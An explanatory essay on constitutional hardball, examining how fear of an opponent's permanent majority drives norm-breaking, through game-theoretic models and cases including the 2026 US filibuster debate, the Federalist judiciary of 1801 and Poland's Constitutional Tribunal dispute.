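# Constitutional hardball and the fear of the other side's permanent majority

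## What constitutional hardball is and why fear of a permanent majority matters

Constitutional hardball is the use of lawful, or at least arguably lawful, powers in ways that break settled unwritten understandings, to gain or keep political power. Parties often defend it by pointing to what their opponents would otherwise do. On 21 September 2026, for instance, President Donald Trump urged Republican senators to abolish the filibuster, the Senate rule that lets a minority block most bills. He wrote that if they did not, the Democrats would, and he would be "the last Republican President" (Willis, *Frenzied Trump warns he’ll become ‘last Republican president’*, 2026).

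Trump warned that Democrats, once rid of the filibuster, would make states of Puerto Rico and Washington, D.C., gain four senators and eight House members from them, and take control of how the country votes, after which no Republican could win an election again. The feared outcome is a permanent majority, a hold on power that opponents believe no future election will end. Republican senators did not act on the warning. *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* (Mesa, 2026) reports that their leader, John Thune, repeatedly said he lacked the votes. On 3 November the Democrats won enough seats to take over the Senate in January 2027.

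### Tushnet's definition

The American constitutional scholar Mark Tushnet named the practice in *Constitutional Hardball* (2004) and gave three marks of it. The move is defensible under standard constitutional doctrine, though sometimes only barely. It conflicts with "pre-constitutional understandings", the assumptions about how government works that lie behind the written text and that officials ordinarily take for granted. The stakes are also extremely high, by which Tushnet means control of the whole national government.

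In 2016 President Barack Obama nominated Merrick Garland to a vacant seat on the Supreme Court, and the Republican majority in the Senate refused to consider him. Fishkin and Pozen, in *Asymmetric Constitutional Hardball*, call the refusal a classic example of constitutional hardball. It was defensible in law, because the Constitution requires the Senate's consent to such appointments and sets no deadline for a vote. But it went against the expectation that senators will at least hear a president's nominee. The seat would also decide which party's appointees formed the Court's majority.

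Even in a classic example, people can dispute whether a settled understanding was broken. Two law professors, Robin Bradley Kar and Jason Mazzone, studied the history of earlier vacancies to work out what the Senate owed Garland, and a third, Josh Chafetz, criticised the choices they had made in reading that history. An unwritten rule has no text to consult, so a party accused of breaking one can usually reply that the rule never existed or never covered this case. Tushnet foresaw a related objection, that hardball is just ordinary constitutional politics under another name, and spent part of the essay answering it.

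Tushnet's definition of constitutional hardball includes fear. Hardball players, Tushnet writes, are "playing for keeps" because they think that losing would be "a serious, perhaps permanent setback to the political positions they hold". In a second summary of the essay, Tushnet expresses this as hope, writing that hardball occurs when politicians see the chance for a permanent transformation of the constitutional order. The two descriptions are compatible, since a lasting transformation by one side could be a lasting defeat for the other. Both depend on what the players believe, and those beliefs can be wrong, so a party can play hardball over a loss that it would have reversed at the next election.

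Tushnet's marks of constitutional hardball include high stakes and anxious politicians, so a researcher who uses them to collect cases will find both in every case. Those cases can't show by themselves whether fear causes norm-breaking. Evidence about cause has to come from elsewhere, in particular from parties that were just as afraid and held back.

Tushnet thought hardball was new in his lifetime as a scholar but not in American history. He reads the events around *Marbury v. Madison* as an example of hardball. In that 1803 case, the Supreme Court struck down part of an act of Congress for the first time.

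### American rules that rest on restraint

The opposite of hardball is forbearance, which means choosing not to use a legal power to its full extent, out of respect for an unwritten norm. Much in American government depends on forbearance, which may surprise readers from countries with detailed modern constitutions.

The size of the Supreme Court, for example, is set by ordinary statute rather than by the Constitution, and Congress has left it at nine since 1869. A party that controlled the House, the Senate and the presidency could add seats and fill them with its own nominees, which Americans call court-packing. In August 2026 James Clyburn, a senior House Democrat, said on television that Congress ought to expand the Court and that 13 was "a pretty good number". Three days later House Republicans forced a vote on a constitutional amendment to fix the number at nine. It won 212 votes to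 206, far short of the two-thirds that an amendment needs. Kuo (2026), in *A “Baker’s Dozen” Justices*, thought both parties were posturing, since Democrats had no near-term way to pass an expansion. Still, the vote was an attempt to turn the norm of nine justices into law just as it began to look weak.

Mid-decade redistricting is a second example. State legislatures draw most of the districts for the House of Representatives, so the party in charge of a state can shape the map to favour its own candidates (gerrymandering). Legislatures redraw the maps after each ten-yearly census and by custom leave them alone until the next one. Redrawing them in between, usually for party gain, breaks that custom. The Columbia law professor David Pozen suggests that Republican legislators in Colorado, Georgia and Texas were playing hardball when they did this in the mid-2000s. Pozen (2019) adds that most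 of the world leaves redistricting to a politically neutral body.

The filibuster grew out of an 1806 change to Senate rules and is not in the Constitution. Ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so 41 senators can stop a bill that a majority supports. Certain budget bills are exempt. Changing the Senate's rules through the regular process is harder. A modest bipartisan package that two senators released in October 2026, for example, needs 67 votes. But a simple majority can vote to establish a new precedent that overrides the written rule, which senators call the nuclear option. Democrats used it in 2013 to end the 60-vote requirement for most presidential nominees, and Republicans extended the change to Supreme Court nominees in 2017. The requirement for ordinary bills survives only as long as enough members of each majority decline to remove it. The Democrats will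 hold 56 seats from January, which, as Greene notes in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (2026), is enough to override the rule but short of the 60 votes needed to end debate.

The filibuster also helps keep the Court at nine justices. Congress can enlarge the Court or admit a state by ordinary bill, so a party with a narrow majority can do neither while 41 senators object. That is why a warning about Puerto Rico came as a demand about Senate procedure. The other barrier is the president's veto, which Trump holds until January 2029. Overriding it takes two-thirds of both chambers, so the sequence he described could hardly begin before he leaves office.

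### Popular majorities and entrenched ones

A "permanent majority" can mean that a party keeps winning because most voters still prefer it, or that it has entrenched itself by changing rules or institutions so that it keeps power even after it loses public support. In the first case, its rivals can end the run by changing their candidates or policies, or by waiting for the government to make mistakes. Woodward-Burns's *Counter-Majoritarian Constitutional Hardball* gives a name to one form of entrenchment, in which legislators bend lawmaking rules to win a legislative majority without winning an electoral one.

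District maps can give a party most of the seats with a minority of the votes. In a hypothetical state with five districts of 100 voters each, a party that wins 51 votes in each of three districts takes a majority of the seats with 153 of the 500 votes, about 31 per cent, even if it gets no votes in the other two. No real map works this neatly, but the same arithmetic explains how a party can keep control of a legislature after losing the popular vote.

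The difference affects what a fearful party may fairly do. Breaking a norm to stop an opponent from rigging the rules can at least claim to protect the voters' choice, but breaking one to stop an opponent from being popular overrides that choice. Politicians conflate the two threats, as Trump did in his post. He described entrenchment when he claimed that Democrats would control the "Voting Mechanisms and Systems". His claim about statehood is harder to classify, because admitting two places that lean Democratic would change the rules to one party's advantage but would also give full representation in Congress to people who now lack it.

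Statehood alone would not have done what he said either. Republicans held 53 Senate seats when he wrote, so four new Democrats would have raised the other side from 47 to 51, leaving Republicans with the majority. Willis also points out that Trump's figures for Republican support in the two places were inaccurate. Calling the majority "permanent" assumed something about future public opinion as well as about rules.

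Because justices serve for life, a Supreme Court majority can outlast several changes of government without anyone bending a rule. In *Democrats should get on board with Supreme Court expansion* (2026), the commentator Brian Tyler Cohen argued that Democrats should move fast because the Court's six-to-three conservative majority might soon become "even more entrenched". Ordinary appointments can entrench a majority, and so can norm-breaking ones like the one that followed the Senate's refusal to consider Merrick Garland.

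### Preemption, retaliation and pretext

A party that says "they would have done it to us" may be describing preemptive hardball, which is breaking a norm first because the party expects the other side to break it. Trump's demand that Republicans abolish the filibuster was a call for this. For it to make sense, Democrats had to be ready to abolish the filibuster themselves, what they did next had to put Republicans out of power for good, and striking first had to help. The last condition is the weakest, because abolishing the rule in 2026 would also have let the next Democratic majority legislate without it. Republicans could have gained only from the laws they passed in the meantime.

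Expectations of this kind can rest on very little evidence. In November, *Democrats may have accidentally triggered Republicans to abolish filibuster*, an article in the conservative outlet Just the News, suggested that the Democrats' refusal to say what they would do with the filibuster might give Republicans a reason to scrap it before the new Senate met. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, had been silent when a reporter asked about his plans for 2029. Political scientists use the term "subversion dilemma" for a situation in which both sides prefer democracy but each undermines it because it expects the other to do so first.

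Retaliation answers a breach that has already happened and is on the public record, whereas a preemptive strike rests on a prediction. After the Senate confirmed Brett Kavanaugh to the Supreme Court in October 2018, Pozen (2018) observed that liberal commentators were discussing impeachment, limits on the Court's jurisdiction and court-packing. He also observed that many Democrats strongly wished to respond to Republican hardball, above all the refusal to consider Merrick Garland's nomination, "with equal or greater vigor". A tactic proposed as retaliation can later become preemptive too. Adding justices was a way to retaliate against Republicans in 2018, and in Cohen's 2026 article it is also a way to prevent something worse. Each party can point to earlier breaches by the other, although Fishkin and Pozen argue that Republicans have played hardball more aggressively since at least the mid-1990s.

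Pretext is a claimed fear that the speaker does not hold, or that did not motivate the act. Trump's warning is a possible example. Goddard, in *Trump Warns He’ll Be ‘Last Republican President’* (2026), quotes a Fox News report that describes the warning as a changed pitch to reluctant senators. Trump had long wanted to end the filibuster for another reason, to pass the SAVE America Act, a voter identification bill that could not reach 60 votes. Because he made the demand before he voiced the fear, the fear may be no more than a better argument for the demand. This evidence is suggestive but well short of proof, since people often have two reasons for wanting something, and Trump may well believe what he posted.

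The senators' inaction is also ambiguous. They may not have believed the warning, or they may have believed it but expected abolition to leave them worse off once they were in the minority.

### Four questions to keep apart

Arguments over cases like this one tend to confuse separate questions, for example by treating proof that a fear was sincere as proof that it was justified. Evidence of sincerity comes from private letters, diaries, records of closed meetings, and actions that required some sacrifice from those who were afraid. Public warnings are weaker evidence because they are useful even to politicians who don't believe them. Data on how long feared majorities lasted can help show whether the fear was accurate, although hardball may itself have cut some of them short. To test whether fear caused the norm-breaking, researchers can compare parties that acted with equally frightened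 parties that held back, and run experiments that randomly raise or lower people's fear and measure what they will then accept. Judging whether the norm-breaking helped requires the later record of elections, laws and counter-moves, along with game theory, which can identify the conditions under which striking first is an advantage.

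## Game theory: when fear of entrenchment makes a party strike first

Fear can restrain a party as well as provoke it. A party in office usually has lawful ways to make the next election easier for itself, but it may leave them unused partly because its rivals will hold the same powers one day. Some formal models of democratic norms rest on this fear of retaliation. They also help explain why the fear stops restraining a party that believes its rivals are about to move first or that its next defeat will be permanent.

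### Restraint through fear of revenge

In *Democracy by Deterrence* (2022), Helmke, Kroeger and Paine try to explain why politicians who want to stay in office ever forgo a legal advantage. They treat a constitution as an incomplete contract that rules out some things, such as cancelling an election, but lets parties "tilt" the contest by lawful means, for example by drawing favourable districts or making it harder for some groups to vote.

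*Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes a model in which two parties, A and B, compete in an endless series of elections. If neither party interferes, each has an even chance of holding office in every period. The party in office can tilt the next election, raising its chance of staying from one half to some higher figure. That figure, which may differ between A and B, measures how far each can tilt elections.

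Parties can refrain from tilting elections without valuing the norm for its own sake, if each expects the other to retaliate. Suppose both hold back as long as neither has ever tilted, but once either does, both tilt at every opportunity from then on (game theorists call this a grim trigger). Party A is in office and considering a new district map that would improve its odds at the next election. If A adopts the map, B will tilt in its own favour once A loses office, which will probably happen at some point, and fair contests will not come back. A keeps the old map if it expects to lose more that way than it would gain from the new one. B reasons the same way when it governs.

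Grillo and colleagues report two conditions for the threat of punishment to keep both parties restrained. Each party must have little room to tilt the system in its favor, or the temptation to do so will be too strong. The parties must also have about the same room, or one will have little to fear from punishment. The written law and the unwritten norm therefore depend on each other, because the law limits how bad things can get once restraint ends.

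In a model like this, being willing to break norms matters as much as keeping them, though people who defend norms tend to stress keeping them. Farrell (2020), in *The Supreme Court and Normcore*, argues that a norm between two opposing sides cannot last if one side exploits every opening while the other supports the norm whatever happens. For the norm to last, each side has to be ready to punish the other's violations, and the other has to know this.

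### When one side has less to fear

A hypothetical example shows why unequal scope is so damaging. Suppose A can raise its chance of staying in office each period to 80 per cent, and B only to 60 per cent. If both tilt whenever they can, A's spells in office will last five periods on average and B's two and a half, so A will govern two-thirds of the time, compared with half under mutual restraint. The threat of a breakdown therefore restrains B but not A.

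Helmke and colleagues trace this inequality to two conditions that must hold together. The law must permit tactics that burden some social groups more than others, and those groups must have sorted into different parties. American law does not let legislators target voters by race or party, but it lets states require photo identification at the polls or bar people with felony convictions from voting, and these rules fall more heavily on minority and poorer voters. If those voters divided evenly between the parties, neither party would gain much from the rules. Mary Kroeger says in the University of Rochester's *Why don’t all politicians resort to antidemocratic tactics to stay in power?* that because race and party are now so closely linked, Republicans, who have more white support, have more legal scope to disenfranchise the other side's voters.

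Geography works in a similar way. Democratic voters cluster in cities, where a mapmaker can pack them into a few overwhelmingly Democratic districts, while Republican voters are more spread out and harder to pack. Helmke and Paine (2022), in *When Strong Institutions Undermine Strong Democracies*, point out that congressional maps were largely neutral between the parties from the 1970s to the 2000s, and that Republican legislatures began to gerrymander aggressively after the 2010 census, when sorting had gone much further. The timing fits the theory, but much else changed in American politics over those decades, and Helmke and colleagues say they did not aim to rule out every other explanation. They also judged the Democrats largely powerless to retaliate, a view that the redistricting contest of 2025 and 2026 has since tested.

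Helmke and Paine point out that forbearance needs both parties, while hardball needs only one to defect. Once the party with less scope for hardball concludes that nothing will deter its rival, it gains nothing from restraint and has a reason to use whatever powers it holds while it still holds them. So the weaker party may break the norm first. This can happen without either party fearing a permanent majority, since each party in the model always keeps some chance of returning to office.

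### A strike that neither side wants

In the deterrence model, parties want to tilt the rules and fear stops them. But a party that would rather hold back may still strike first because it distrusts its rival. This is an assurance game, in which each side does best when both hold back, but holding back is safe only if the other side does too. The table shows the choosing party's payoffs. The numbers in the table and in the later example about repeated elections are invented.

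| The party's choice | The rival holds back | The rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Strike | 2 | 1 |

Let p be the party's estimate of the chance that its rival will hold back. Restraint has an expected value of 3p, because it brings 3 if the rival holds back and nothing otherwise. Striking has an expected value of 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is therefore at least as good as striking when 3p is at least 1 + p, which is when p is at least 1/2. A party that is 80 per cent sure its rival will hold back expects 2.4 from restraint and 1.8 from striking, so it holds back too.

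If the party comes to believe that a rival who strikes first will entrench itself permanently, the 0 in the table becomes −9 and the other payoffs stay the same. The expected payoff from restraint is then 3p − 9(1 − p), or 12p − 9, which beats striking only if p is above 10/11, about 91 per cent. A party that is 80 per cent sure its rival will hold back now expects 0.6 from restraint and still expects 1.8 from striking, so it strikes, even though its opinion of the rival has not changed and it would still rather both sides held back.

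More generally, if being struck costs L, restraint requires p to be at least (1 + L)/(2 + L). With a loss of 99, the party has to be 99 per cent sure that its rival will hold back. Politicians who describe the next defeat as the end of their party are in effect raising L, and supporters who believe them will need far more trust in the other side before restraint looks sensible. Fear alone never justifies a strike if the rival is certain to hold back, but such certainty is rare in politics.

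The rival can make the same calculation, so if it suspects that the party fears permanent defeat, it will expect a strike and become readier to strike too. The party can foresee this and trust the rival even less. Two parties that both want restraint may therefore each decide to play hardball before either has broken a norm, and each then gets a payoff of 1 instead of 3.

All this assumes that striking protects a party. In the table, a party that strikes gets 1 rather than −9 if its rival strikes too. But some acts of hardball, such as abolishing the filibuster, as Trump has demanded of Republicans, don't stop the rival from entrenching itself. In that case a party gets −9 whenever its rival strikes, whether or not it strikes too. Its expected payoff is 11p − 9 from striking and 12p − 9 from restraint, so restraint is never the worse choice, however little the party trusts its rival.

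### Why the subversion dilemma is not a prisoner's dilemma

Braley, Lenz, Adjodah and colleagues, in *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding* (2023), found that American partisans are willing to subvert democratic norms to the extent that they believe the other side would. A companion post of the same title compares this subversion dilemma to a prisoner's dilemma, on the grounds that once each side fears the other will defect, defecting becomes its "dominant strategy".

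The comparison does not quite fit. A dominant strategy is the best choice whatever the other side does, so fear of what the other side will do cannot be what makes it dominant. If striking a restrained rival paid 4 instead of 2, the original table would become a prisoner's dilemma. Striking would then pay 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, which is 1 more than restraint pays at every value of p. A party with these payoffs would strike even a rival it trusted completely, and good news about the rival would not change its choice. Yet when Braley and colleagues told partisans that their opponents were more committed to democratic norms than they had thought, the partisans became more committed themselves, as people in an assurance game would.

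The remedy depends on which game the parties are playing. In an assurance game, credible information that the other side will hold back can be enough to prevent a first strike. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, that information doesn't help, so someone has to change the payoffs, for instance by adding penalties or giving the disputed power to a neutral body.

The post's better comparison is to the security dilemma in international relations, in which states that want only safety may arm or attack because they cannot be sure of one another's intentions. The comparison also suggests how a well-meaning party might earn trust. In a model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, a peaceful state can reassure another by making a concession large enough to be credible. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* describes laboratory experiments that strongly supported the direction of the effects Kydd's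 model predicts. A party might send such a signal by letting an independent commission draw its state's district maps while the party still controls the legislature. However, politicians may not interpret that gesture the way the experimental subjects interpreted theirs.

Voters and leaders may be playing different games. Voters who would be content with fair elections face a problem of trust. An ambitious leader may prefer a lopsided victory to a fair contest, and so face a prisoner's dilemma. Such a leader can still have reason to hold back if the two sides expect to compete again.

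### Elections that might be the last

Suppose that mutual restraint gives each party 3 at every election, that tilting against a restrained rival gives 4 once, and that after retaliation both parties get 1 at every later election. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, is the weight a party gives a payoff at the next election relative to the same payoff now. Let q be the probability that the contest stays open after each election, meaning that the rival can still regain power and retaliate. If the contest closes, assume for simplicity that the party's earlier choices don't affect its later payoffs, which can then be set to zero.

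A payoff at the next election is then worth qd times as much as the same payoff today, and its value shrinks by the same factor with each further election. Permanent restraint is worth 3/(1 − qd). Tilting is worth 4 now and 1 at each later election, or 4 + qd/(1 − qd) in total. Restraint is at least as good if qd is at least 1/3. That fraction is the immediate gain from tilting (4 − 3) divided by the gap between the payoff from tilting and the payoff after retaliation (4 − 1).

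For a patient party with a discount factor of 0.9, restraint is worth 30 and tilting 13 if the party is certain that the contest will stay open. If it puts that probability, q, at 0.2, restraint is worth about 3.7 and tilting about 4.2. Tilting becomes the better choice when q falls below about 0.37. A party that believes it is fighting the last competitive election sets q near zero, so it will tilt however patient it is.

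In the assurance game, fear made misplaced trust more harmful. Here it makes the party discount the future rewards of restraint. This happens whether or not the fear is justified, because the calculation uses only the party's own estimate of q. A party that expects to win for good has the same low q, because it sees no rival coming back to punish it. Tushnet described hardball as both a response to a feared permanent setback and a bid for permanent transformation, and in this example the two lead to the same choice. The confident party may be even more tempted if its tilting helps to close the contest in its own favour.

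The example also assumes that hardball lowers the parties' combined payoff, which is 6 at each election if both show restraint and 2 if both tilt. If the parties cared only about time in office, the total would be fixed. With equal abilities to tilt, the party in office would then gain by starting, because its own advantage would come first and its rival's later. Deterrence in this example depends on the parties caring about something that tilting destroys, such as laws that survive a change of government or decent treatment in opposition.

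Close competition matters in other models too. In a model by Miller (2021) that Grillo and colleagues review, an incumbent refrains from grabbing power only if both sides have a reasonable chance of winning. An incumbent with poor prospects grabs power because it has no other way to stay in office. When the incumbent's prospects are excellent, the opposition is so desperate that it calls protests too often, and the incumbent responds by subverting democracy more often.

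### Parties that buy insurance

Governments that expect to lose power sometimes create institutions that limit whoever governs, instead of turning to hardball. Insurance theory is one explanation. The legal scholar J. Mark Ramseyer put forward an early version in 1994, and Tom Ginsburg applied the idea to constitutional courts. Independent judges sometimes strike down what a governing party does, but once that party is out of office, they can stop its successors from sweeping away its laws, shutting it out of politics or prosecuting its leaders. The party accepts limits on its power now in return for protection later, much as a policyholder pays a premium. A party certain to stay in power has no reason to accept those limits.

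Ginsburg, in *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, tested the idea on Eastern Europe by comparing the design of each country's court with the strength of the largest party in its legislature. Countries with divided or deadlocked politics tended to have independent and powerful courts. Davis, in *The "Case" for Independent Courts*, extends the argument to autocracies and contends that rulers who see a higher risk of losing office are more likely to tolerate or create independent courts, to protect themselves against reprisals.

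*When are Judges and Bureaucrats Left Independent?* (Rasmusen and Ramseyer, 2001) bases a related "alternating-parties" explanation on repeated games, and uses it to account for differences between Japan in the 1920s, Japan from 1950 to 1990 and the American federal courts. Much as in the example with d and q, a party that expects to alternate in office with its rival has a reason to leave the judges alone, provided the rival will do so too.

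That proviso helps to explain how the same expectation of defeat can lead to opposite behaviour. Strong courts insure a losing party only if the winners leave them intact. A party that expects to lose to a popular opponent who keeps to the rules therefore gains a great deal from strong courts, and gains more the longer it expects to be out of office. If it instead expects its opponent to pack the courts or ignore their rulings, they offer it no protection, and striking first may look like the only option left. So whether the permanent majority a party fears is popular or entrenched should matter at least as much as how likely it thinks defeat is.

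Insurance and hardball can also be hard to tell apart. A party about to leave office might strengthen the courts and fill them with its allies in the same week, which would both protect it against abuse by its successors and prolong its power against the voters' choice. Whether the judges were already independent, and who chose them, would be better evidence of the party's purpose than the courts' new powers.

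The evidence for insurance theory has a rival explanation too. *Political Competition and Judicial Independence* presents a model in which competition for seats makes it harder for legislators to enact their programmes, however likely the government is to change, and a legislature divided among many parties makes court intervention more likely. In a sample of democracies, courts became more independent in practice as legislatures became more fragmented or as more seats changed hands. Ginsburg's Eastern European pattern could therefore come partly from weak legislatures, even if no politician was seeking protection against a future loss of power. Insurance theory may also fit less well outside consolidated democracies. *Judges and Politicians*, a chapter on the origins of judicial independence, sets out a separate theory of "strategic pressure" for those regimes.

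### What the models leave out

The worked examples take p and q as given, but in politics somebody usually supplies these estimates, often somebody who gains if they are low. Braley and colleagues suggest that aspiring autocrats may set off backsliding by accusing their opponents of subverting democracy. In Miller's model, the opposition can "cry wolf" about a power grab because it wants the office for itself. Miller finds that citizens who are quicker to defend democracy can make it less stable, because their readiness gives the opposition more reason to raise false alarms.

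Kaufman (2006), in *Symbolic Politics or Rational Choice?*, examined Rui de Figueiredo and Barry Weingast's model of ethnic war, in which leaders in danger of losing power provoke violence and ordinary people, unable to tell who started it, reasonably come to fear the other group. Kaufman compared the model with events in Sudan in 1983 and Rwanda in 1994 and concluded that it failed, because the leaders' violent strategies predictably cost them power and public uncertainty about their intentions explained little of their support. Kaufman gave more weight to hostile myths and emotion. A dispute over Senate rules is very different from ethnic war, but the criticism applies to any account that assumes frightened people work out probabilities.

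A party is also made up of members who discount the future differently, so a senator about to retire may see a rule very differently from one with thirty years ahead. Goldstein and Schumock (2025) model norms that limit executive power and find that these norms depend on accountability inside the party, differences in patience among its members, and what members expect from the party out of power. Grillo and colleagues also describe a model by Hollyer and others (2023) in which members of the ruling party can restrain their own leader but lose something by removing one who wins elections, so in this model popular leaders are the least restrained.

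Voters hardly appear in the deterrence model, where two restrained parties are equally likely to win an election. A party therefore cannot build a lasting majority by being popular or lose votes by cheating. Models that include voters differ on how much protection the electorate gives. In Milan Svolik's model, voters with strong policy preferences tolerate manipulation by their own side, so polarisation makes cheating safer. In *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, Fearon (2006) considers citizens who can always protest or rebel, which gives a government a reason to hold elections even if the opposition is too weak to punish it.

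The effect of polarisation also varies between models. *Institutions and Political Restraint* (Invernizzi and Ting, 2023) studies a majority party that can change policy but faces formal barriers and informal norms. In its model, greater polarisation makes the best available norms easier to uphold, though it leaves people worse off. So game theory does not establish that polarised parties must end up in hardball.

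Finally, a grim trigger requires both sides to agree on when someone has broken the rule. That is hard when the rule is unwritten, as the dispute over Merrick Garland's nomination showed. If one party sees a breach where the other sees ordinary politics, each may believe it is the one retaliating.

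## Historical cases: parties that acted before a feared rival took power

In the United States in 1801 and Poland in 2015, majorities about to lose power filled courts with judges of their choosing. In Algeria in 1992 and Thailand in 2014, people who expected to lose an election stopped it, and the army took control. The Algerian and Thai events went beyond constitutional hardball into force, but their defenders used an argument familiar from hardball, that the other side would never leave office once it took power.

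### The Federalists and the courts, 1801–02

In the elections of 1800, Thomas Jefferson's Republicans (not today's party) beat President John Adams and the Federalists, winning the presidency and both houses of Congress. They were due to take office on 4 March 1801. On 13 February, Adams signed a Judiciary Act that created 16 federal circuit judgeships and would cut the Supreme Court from six seats to five at the next vacancy, denying Jefferson an appointment. Adams spent his last weeks in office filling the new judgeships, mostly with Federalists, and also appointed 42 justices of the peace for the District of Columbia.

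Federalist newspapers had told voters that Jefferson would bring the violence of the French Revolution to America, but a private letter is a better guide to what the party's leaders believed. In February 1801, the Federalist senator Gouverneur Morris wrote that his party faced "a heavy gale of adverse wind" and asked whether anyone could blame them for "casting many anchors". He also thought they would probably use the chance to find jobs for their friends. The worry looks sincere, but a gale is temporary, and Morris does not sound as if he expected to have lost for good. The new judgeships resemble the insurance that a departing party arranges for itself, except that the Federalists picked all the judges themselves. The Judiciary Act of 1801 also had an older purpose, because Supreme Court justices had complained for years about travelling to hold circuit courts, and Federalists had proposed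 a reform before they lost the election.

Jefferson saw the Act only as entrenchment, and wrote in December 1801 that the Federalists had "retired into the judiciary as a strong hold". In March 1802 the Republican Congress repealed the Act, by a single vote in the Senate. The repeal was hardball in return, because the Constitution lets federal judges keep their offices "during good behaviour" and Congress got round this by abolishing the offices. Congress then changed the Supreme Court's calendar so that the justices did not meet again until February 1803. The justices upheld the repeal six days after deciding *Marbury v. Madison*, a suit by one of Adams's justices of the peace whose commission the new administration had withheld. Republicans went on to remove one Federalist judge by impeachment and tried to remove a Supreme Court justice, Samuel Chase, whom the Senate acquitted in 1805.

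It is easier here than in most cases to judge whether the feared rival would have entrenched itself, because the Federalists' move did not keep the Republicans out of power. The Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress for more than twenty years, and the Federalists never won back any of the three. But the Republicans kept control by winning elections against opponents who were free to campaign. The circuit judgeships lasted little more than a year. Adams's choice of John Marshall as chief justice in January 1801 served the Federalists far better. Adams made it after the election defeat, but it filled an existing vacancy in the ordinary way, and Marshall stayed until 1835.

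### Poland, 2015: five judges for three seats

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, which can strike down laws, has 15 judges, and the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, elects them for nine-year terms. Five terms were due to end in late 2015, three on 6 November and two on 2 and 8 December. The parliamentary election fell on 25 October, and polls pointed to a victory for the right-wing Law and Justice party (PiS). In June the governing liberal-centrist Civic Platform passed a law that allowed the outgoing Sejm to fill all five seats. The Sejm elected the five judges on 8 October, at its last sitting.

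Filling the November seats was defensible because the new Sejm might not have met by then, but that reason did not apply to the December seats. Civic Platform expected to lose and was trying to protect its influence, according to European Pravda's *How political infighting paralysed Poland's constitutional court* (2026). This is a journalist's interpretation, written more than ten years later, but the timing supports it. I-CONnect (2015), a blog on comparative constitutional law, identified the June provision as the trigger for the PiS backlash.

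President Andrzej Duda, a PiS ally, refused to swear in Civic Platform's judges. In a late November night session, the new PiS majority pushed through a measure that, as Global Voices (2015) reported, declared all five elections illegal. On 2 December it elected five judges of its own, and Duda swore them in. The Constitutional Tribunal then ruled that the old Sejm had validly filled the November seats but not the December ones, and that a president must promptly take the oath of a judge whom the Sejm has elected. Under that ruling, Civic Platform should have had three judges and PiS two. PiS rejected it, so three of its judges held seats to which the old Sejm had validly elected others. Poles came to call them *dublerzy*, or understudies.

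PiS presented all this as retaliation. There had been a real breach, but a proportionate response would have replaced two judges, not five. Later in December, PiS also changed the Tribunal's procedures. A full bench would need 13 judges present and a two-thirds majority to rule, and the Tribunal would have to take cases in the order they arrived and wait six months before most hearings. Only 12 judges held undisputed seats, so the Tribunal could not reach 13 unless it admitted one of PiS's disputed judges or Duda swore in one of the judges he had refused. The Venice Commission (2016), the Council of Europe's panel of constitutional experts, concluded that the changes together would make the Tribunal ineffective as a guarantor of the constitution.

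PiS also had an older motive. The Salt Lake Tribune quoted Jacek Kucharczyk, a critic of the party who directed a Warsaw think tank, as saying that the Tribunal had "curbed its power 10 years ago", when PiS was previously in government. PiS also went on to take over public broadcasting, the prosecution service and much of the judiciary, although Civic Platform had done nothing comparable to provoke it there. So the October appointments probably gave PiS a better excuse, and perhaps a quicker start, rather than a reason it would otherwise have lacked.

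Civic Platform gained nothing from its five appointments to Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, because none of the judges ever sat. Even if they had, they would only have slowed PiS down, since a party that governs for eight years normally fills most seats on a court with nine-year terms. By 19 November 2015 the journalist Samuel Pereira was already calling the affair a "classic boomerang". The Venice Commission held that both majorities had acted unconstitutionally, as European Sources Online records. The Commission proposed a constitutional amendment requiring a qualified majority to elect judges, so that no government could fill the court alone, the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights reported at the time. Poland has not adopted the amendment.

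PiS did not turn out to have a permanent majority. Its vote rose from 38 to 44 per cent in 2019 but fell to 35.4 per cent in October 2023, against 53.7 per cent for the opposition parties, and it left office. It lost even though the contest was uneven. Szwed (2025) argues in *Choice Illusions* that elections in Poland and Hungary became "decidedly unfair" under their populist governments. But PiS faced limits that the Hungarian ruling party, Fidesz, did not. It relied on coalition partners and never controlled a constitutional majority, private media balanced the state broadcaster, and the opposition kept some strength. PiS did entrench itself in the court, and its appointees still controlled the Tribunal after it left office.

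### Tusk's attempt to undo the result

Donald Tusk became Poland's prime minister in December 2023 after promising to restore the rule of law, but the president could veto his bills. Bill and Stanley (2025), in *Democracy After Illiberalism*, describe the problem as a trilemma. Voters and European institutions wanted repairs that were quick, effective and beyond legal reproach, and the government could usually achieve only two of the three.

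Within two weeks of taking office, Tusk's government replaced the boards of the public broadcasters, which PiS had turned into propaganda outlets. The culture minister argued that company law gave the state this power as sole shareholder. A court refused to register the new boards. The minister then put the companies into liquidation, which courts eventually accepted. The dispute over the national prosecutor was closer to the events of 2015. Before the 2023 election, PiS had changed the law so that nobody could dismiss the prosecutor without the president's agreement, which protected its own appointee against a defeat it could foresee. Tusk's justice minister got round this by declaring that the prosecutor had never validly held the post. Independent lawyers doubted that either move was legal. Bill and Stanley see a good deal of "pretext-hunting" and self-interest in both, since waiting would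 have left hostile broadcasters in place during the 2024 elections.

In September 2024, Tusk told a meeting of judges and scholars that the government might have to take "actions that may be inconsistent with the letter of the law". He appealed to "militant democracy", the idea that a democracy may put effective self-defence ahead of strict procedure. Bill and Stanley surveyed Polish voters and found that many of Tusk's supporters accepted such reasoning.

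The slower, legal route depended on a friendlier president, but in June 2025 the PiS-backed candidate, Karol Nawrocki, won the presidency by 50.9 per cent to 49.1. Bill and Stanley suspect that Tusk's record hurt both through its lack of results, which probably discouraged his voters, and through its legal short cuts, which may have roused his opponents. The election result alone doesn't show how much each mattered.

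Tusk's government had meanwhile ignored the Tribunal and refused to publish its rulings. PiS had done the same in 2016, when the Tribunal struck down the procedural changes. The legal grounds for the two refusals differed, because the European Court of Human Rights and the EU's Court of Justice had both ruled against the Tribunal as PiS had reshaped it. The Venice Commission still criticised Tusk's refusal, as Schultz and Krzyżanowska (2026) acknowledge in *Halloween at the Constitutional Tribunal*, which otherwise favours the government's case.

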